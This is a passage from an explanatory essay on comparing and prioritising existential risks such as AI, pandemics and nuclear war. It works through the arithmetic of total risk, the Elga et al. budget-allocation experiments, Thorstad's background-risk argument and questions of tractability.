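| Three risks, evenly spread | AI | 30% | 27.2% | 24.3 points |
| | Pandemics | 10% | 8.0% | 6.3 points |
| | Nuclear war | 10% | 8.0% | 6.3 points |

As in the earlier example of AI and pandemics, stand-alone risks understate the gaps between dangers. With three risks, AI is 3 times as large as either of the others by stand-alone risk, 3.4 times by realised risk and 3.9 times by removal effect. Part of the reason is that eliminating AI risk leaves two 10% risks, whereas eliminating pandemics leaves the 30% risk from AI and one 10% risk.

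The gap widens as the larger risk grows. In Appendix D of *The Precipice*, Ord considers independent risks of 90% and 10%, which give a total of 91%. Eliminating the smaller risk lowers the total to 90%, while eliminating the larger lowers it to 10%. The larger risk is nine times the smaller, but eliminating it reduces the total by 81 times as much.

The reductions in total risk from eliminating each risk alone don't add up to the total. In the example of three risks, they come to 36.9 percentage points, while total risk is 43.3%. The other 6.4 points are futures in which two or three of the risks would each have been enough to cause an existential catastrophe, so eliminating only one wouldn't prevent it. Success against one risk therefore makes work on the others more valuable. Eliminating pandemics lowers total risk by 6.3 points while the 30% AI risk remains, but by 9 points once the AI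 risk is eliminated.

### When the risks are related

When there are only two risks, eliminating the one with the higher stand-alone risk always lowers the total more, however the two are related. Eliminating either one lowers the total by its stand-alone risk minus the overlap, and the overlap is the same for both. In the earlier war example, A and B have stand-alone risks of 10% and 12% and overlap in 2.6% of futures, so eliminating A lowers the total by 7.4 percentage points and eliminating B lowers it by 9.4.

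With three or more risks, eliminating the one with the largest stand-alone risk may not reduce the total the most. Suppose A and B each have a stand-alone risk of 10% but would occur in exactly the same futures, perhaps because both depend on the collapse of international safety rules. C has a risk of 8%, all of it in other futures, so the total is 18%. Eliminating A alone leaves the total at 18%, because B would still occur wherever A would have. Eliminating C, the smallest of the three, lowers the total to 10%.

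A funder who suspects this pattern should look for the common cause. In the war example, preventing the war would lower total risk from 19.4% to 9.75%, a slightly larger reduction than eliminating either A or B. A ranking of only the direct causes of extinction would omit the war, because the war itself never destroys humanity.

### Cutting a risk without eliminating it

Few projects could eliminate an existential risk, so funders mostly compare partial reductions. If a project lowers a stand-alone risk by *d* percentage points, total risk falls by *d* times the chance of surviving the other risks. Suppose the stand-alone risks are 30% from AI, 10% from pandemics and 10% from a third source. A one-point cut in AI risk then lowers total risk by 0.81 points, while a one-point cut in pandemic risk lowers it by 0.63. Total risk therefore falls more when the same cut is made to a larger stand-alone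 risk.

To compare projects, a funder can divide the cut each one makes in a danger's probability, *d*, by the chance of surviving that danger, 1 − *q*. The project with the highest result lowers total risk most. Multiplying the result by *S*, the chance of surviving all the dangers, gives the fall in total risk, but *S* is the same for every project and doesn't affect the ranking.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) describes a case in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it increases the chance of surviving both from 1.6% to 3.6%, rather than to 3.2%. The smaller increase helps more because it more than doubles the chance of surviving the first catastrophe, while the larger one exactly doubles the chance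 of surviving the second.

### Dividing a budget

Elga and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. In their model, each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount, which can differ between risks. If *s* is the chance of surviving a risk without any spending, *a* is the increase the whole budget would buy, and *v* is the share of the budget spent on that risk, the aim is to maximise the product of *s* + *a* × *v* across all the risks.

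The best way to divide the budget depends only on each risk's ratio *s* / *a*, which Elga and colleagues call its "complacency", the number of whole budgets it would take to double the chance of surviving that risk. A low ratio means that the chance of survival is low, that spending raises it a lot, or both. The funder should spend on the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio rises to match the next lowest, then spend equally on both risks until their ratios match the third lowest, and so on.

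For example, suppose a funder has $100 million and faces two risks:

- Humanity has a 40% chance of surviving the first, which the whole budget would raise to 80%. The ratio is 1.
- It has a 45% chance of surviving the second, which the whole budget would raise to 75%. The ratio is 1.5.

The first $50 million should go to the first risk, which raises its ratio to 1.5. The funder should then split the remaining $50 million equally.

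| Spending on first risk | Spending on second risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 18% |
| Nothing | $100 million | 30% |
| $50 million | $50 million | 36% |
| $100 million | Nothing | 36% |
| $75 million | $25 million | 36.75% |

Elga and colleagues tested how well people do this without help by asking American volunteers to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. Each volunteer received six problems, chosen at random from 120. Each problem listed three independent disasters, the chance of each, and the amount by which a hypothetical $100 million would lower that chance. Volunteers had to divide the money to minimise the probability that any of the disasters occurred. Of 1,199 people recruited for the first experiment in November 2023, 783 finished it and passed an attention check.

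On average, the volunteers spread the money too evenly. They correctly spent more where money would do more, but they did not give enough to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues measured this by fitting a simple rule that gives separate weights to the chance of survival and to the effect of spending. The fitted weights were 3.63 on survival and 2.98 on the effect of spending for the best allocations, and 0.97 and 2.39 for the volunteers' allocations. The volunteers therefore gave the effect of spending about 80% of the weight it had in the best allocations, but gave survival only about a quarter.

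One possible explanation is that the wording hid the relevant number. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues described the money as raising the chance of avoiding each disaster. One version (797 people in the analysis) gave the chances of survival with and without the full budget. Another (492 people) also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. The whole analysis covers 2,072 people. Neither version improved the allocations, and the multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% failed the attention check in that version, compared with about a third in the others.

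Elga and colleagues recommend that advisers present complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of presenting projects one at a time with their risk reduction per dollar. The table above uses this format for the two-risk example, and a reader can choose the last row without knowing anything about ratios. The experiments did not test this format, so its advantage remains a prediction.

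The volunteers' even allocations might also be less mistaken outside the experiment. The volunteers were told that every dollar would do as much as the one before, but real projects usually have diminishing returns, which favour spreading money around. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is unrealistic and that they tested laypeople, not policymakers.

### When every risk is small

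The experiment's problems also described a world far more dangerous than most people think ours is. In one problem, three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. After Elga posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that humanity is very likely to survive the near future. If every risk is no more than about 10%, the chance of surviving the others is close to one, and the funder can add up the cuts in each risk. The best choice is then the project that buys the largest cut per dollar. Elga and colleagues found that people are fairly good at this kind of comparison.

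Elga agreed that the effect nearly disappears when all the risks are close to zero, and gave two examples to show how large it is otherwise. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the first chance slightly does 10% more good than raising the second by the same amount. If the first chance is 80%, it does about 24% more good. He concluded that above 90% "the difference is modest".

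Treating a percentage point of AI risk as equal to a percentage point of pandemic risk matters only if the AI risk is large. Suppose Ord's estimates of one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics each assume that no other catastrophe occurs. Cutting the AI risk by one point then lowers the total risk by 7% more than cutting the pandemic risk by one point. Nobody knows the cost of either cut to within 7%, so the difference is too small to affect the choice. If the AI risk is 50%, a one-point cut to it lowers the total risk by nearly twice as much, and someone who compares only the percentage-point reductions could choose the wrong project.

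### Background risk and the value of surviving

The value of lowering total risk depends partly on how long humanity would then survive. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if other dangers are likely to destroy humanity soon anyway, preventing one catastrophe is worth less than people often suppose.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined a $250 billion programme that would permanently reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level, and assumed that without extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. One of their models puts the risk at up to 1.4 in 10,000 per century. At that level, the programme would cost about $18 for each year of human life it saves.

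Thorstad then adds the *background risk*, meaning the risk from everything except biology. If the total risk stays at 20% a century, the cost rises to about $7,100 per year of life, but at 1% a century it is still about $18. A higher total raises the cost because there are fewer centuries in which the programme can prevent a biological catastrophe, and because each catastrophe it prevents adds less time before something else destroys humanity.

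A programme that lowered biological risk only in this century would cost about $35,000 per year of life if the total risk were 20%, and $1,800 if it were 1%. Thorstad thinks this comparison is more realistic because people today can do little about risks in the distant future. He derives a figure of about $100 per year of life for the best global health programmes from estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

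In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) sets out the general argument using a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century is equally valuable, the total risk *r* is the same in each century, and an existential catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*) / *r* centuries, which is four centuries at a 20% risk and 999 at 0.1%.

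If pandemics were the only danger, so that the total risk *r* is 1%, eliminating a one-percentage-point pandemic risk for this century only would add an expected century of human life. If other dangers bring *r* to 20%, the expected gain is a twentieth of a century, even though the pandemic risk and the work needed to remove it may be the same.

Risk might be easier to reduce when there is more of it. In the model, halving a 20% risk for one century is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk. If the same work would halve either risk, it is equally valuable in both cases. A higher risk therefore does not make the work more valuable, whether the work removes a fixed amount of risk or a fixed proportion of it. Many people who worry about existential risk expect the opposite. *High risk, low reward*, a later statement of the argument, directs it against the claim that the best work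 on existential risk has astronomical value.

If later centuries are more valuable than this one, reducing this century's risk is worth more, but only a little more if the risk stays high. With a constant risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 times the value of the present century if all centuries are equally valuable. It is worth 4.5 times that value if a century's value grows with the square of its distance from today. With the same growth and a constant risk of 0.2% per century, the cut is worth almost 50,000 times the value of the present century.

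The most important reply is that risk may not stay high. Many people who think this century is dangerous also expect humanity to reach safety if it survives a *time of perils*, a relatively short period in which technology has outrun people's ability to manage it. Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the case for reducing existential risk, provided the period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. His formula gives these values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries:

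| How long the risk stays at 20% | Risk falls to 1% a century | Risk falls to 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| This century only | 2.0 | 20 |
| Two centuries | 1.6 | 16 |
| Ten centuries | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Twenty centuries | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| For ever | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false because, if new technology creates most of the danger and keeps advancing, it is hard to see why the danger should subside. But *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. If there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century, the expected value of the cut is about 2.1 centuries, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case.

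The arithmetic in that reply seems right, so the remaining dispute is about how much weight a decision should give to a small chance of a very long future. Thorstad's criticism still holds against any calculation that assumes humanity will last a million years once it has dealt with pandemics.

The dispute matters more for choosing between existential risk and global health than for choosing between pandemics and AI. If two projects each lower this century's total risk by one percentage point and change nothing afterwards, they are equally valuable whatever the background risk in later centuries. That later risk can affect their ranking if one project has lasting effects. For example, controlling AI might also protect people from later pandemics, while a system for deflecting asteroids would have to keep working century after century.

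### Cost, tractability and other effects

The probabilities don't show how much money it would take to reduce a risk, or whether anyone knows how. In *The Precipice*, Ord asks where a funder's extra time or money would most reduce total risk, which isn't necessarily in work on the largest risk.

In the earlier example of a 30% AI risk and two 10% risks, if $100 million could lower either the AI risk by half a percentage point or the pandemic risk by one point, the AI project would reduce total risk by about 0.4 points and the pandemic project by 0.63. The pandemic project is the better choice, although AI is the larger danger by stand-alone risk, realised risk and removal effect.

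Risks quite likely differ in *tractability*, or how readily they respond to effort. Researchers understand fairly well how infections spread, and much of the remaining work is in engineering and regulation. They agree much less on what would make a very capable AI system safe. That could make spending on AI safety less effective on average, although it could also mean that one good idea would help a great deal. How much others already spend matters too, because the first few projects in a neglected field are often the best.

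Ord suggests that when funders have no idea which risk is more tractable, the world should spend on each risk "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". "Contribution" has several possible meanings here, as it does in *Total existential risk*. The table shows the share of spending the larger risk would get under each meaning, assuming the risks are independent and their hazard rates keep a constant ratio.

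| Measure of contribution | AI, with risks of 30%, 10% and 10% | Larger danger, with risks of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk | 60% | 90% |
| Realised risk | 63% | 96% |
| Removal effect | 66% | 99% |

The choice of measure moves only a few per cent of the budget in the first case, but in the second it determines whether the smaller danger gets a tenth of the money or about a hundredth. Ord's rule is a starting point for people who know nothing about tractability. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, suggests that they might do better to spend a substantial share of the budget on learning about it.

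Projects also have effects that total existential risk doesn't measure. Better vaccines would save lives even in pandemics that humanity would survive without them, and a treaty that prevented a nuclear war could save hundreds of millions of people even if the war posed little risk of extinction. Existential catastrophes also may not all be equally bad. Sienicki and Sienicki express the expected loss from an event as its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens, and note that estimating the average loss requires explicit value judgements. A funder who thinks extinction is much worse than a permanent dictatorship should give it much more weight when comparing projects that address the two risks.

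Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that even without a precise probability, researchers can ask which projects would remain effective across a range of plausible assumptions. In the example of the two $100 million projects, the pandemic project is the better choice unless the stand-alone AI risk exceeds 55%, provided the AI project always lowers that risk by half a percentage point. If the AI project instead removes a fixed fraction of the risk, one sixtieth, the threshold is 40%. Someone who thinks the AI risk is between 5% and 35% can therefore choose the pandemic project without settling on a figure. Someone who thinks it is around 50% first has to find out whether the AI project would lower the risk by more if the risk were higher.
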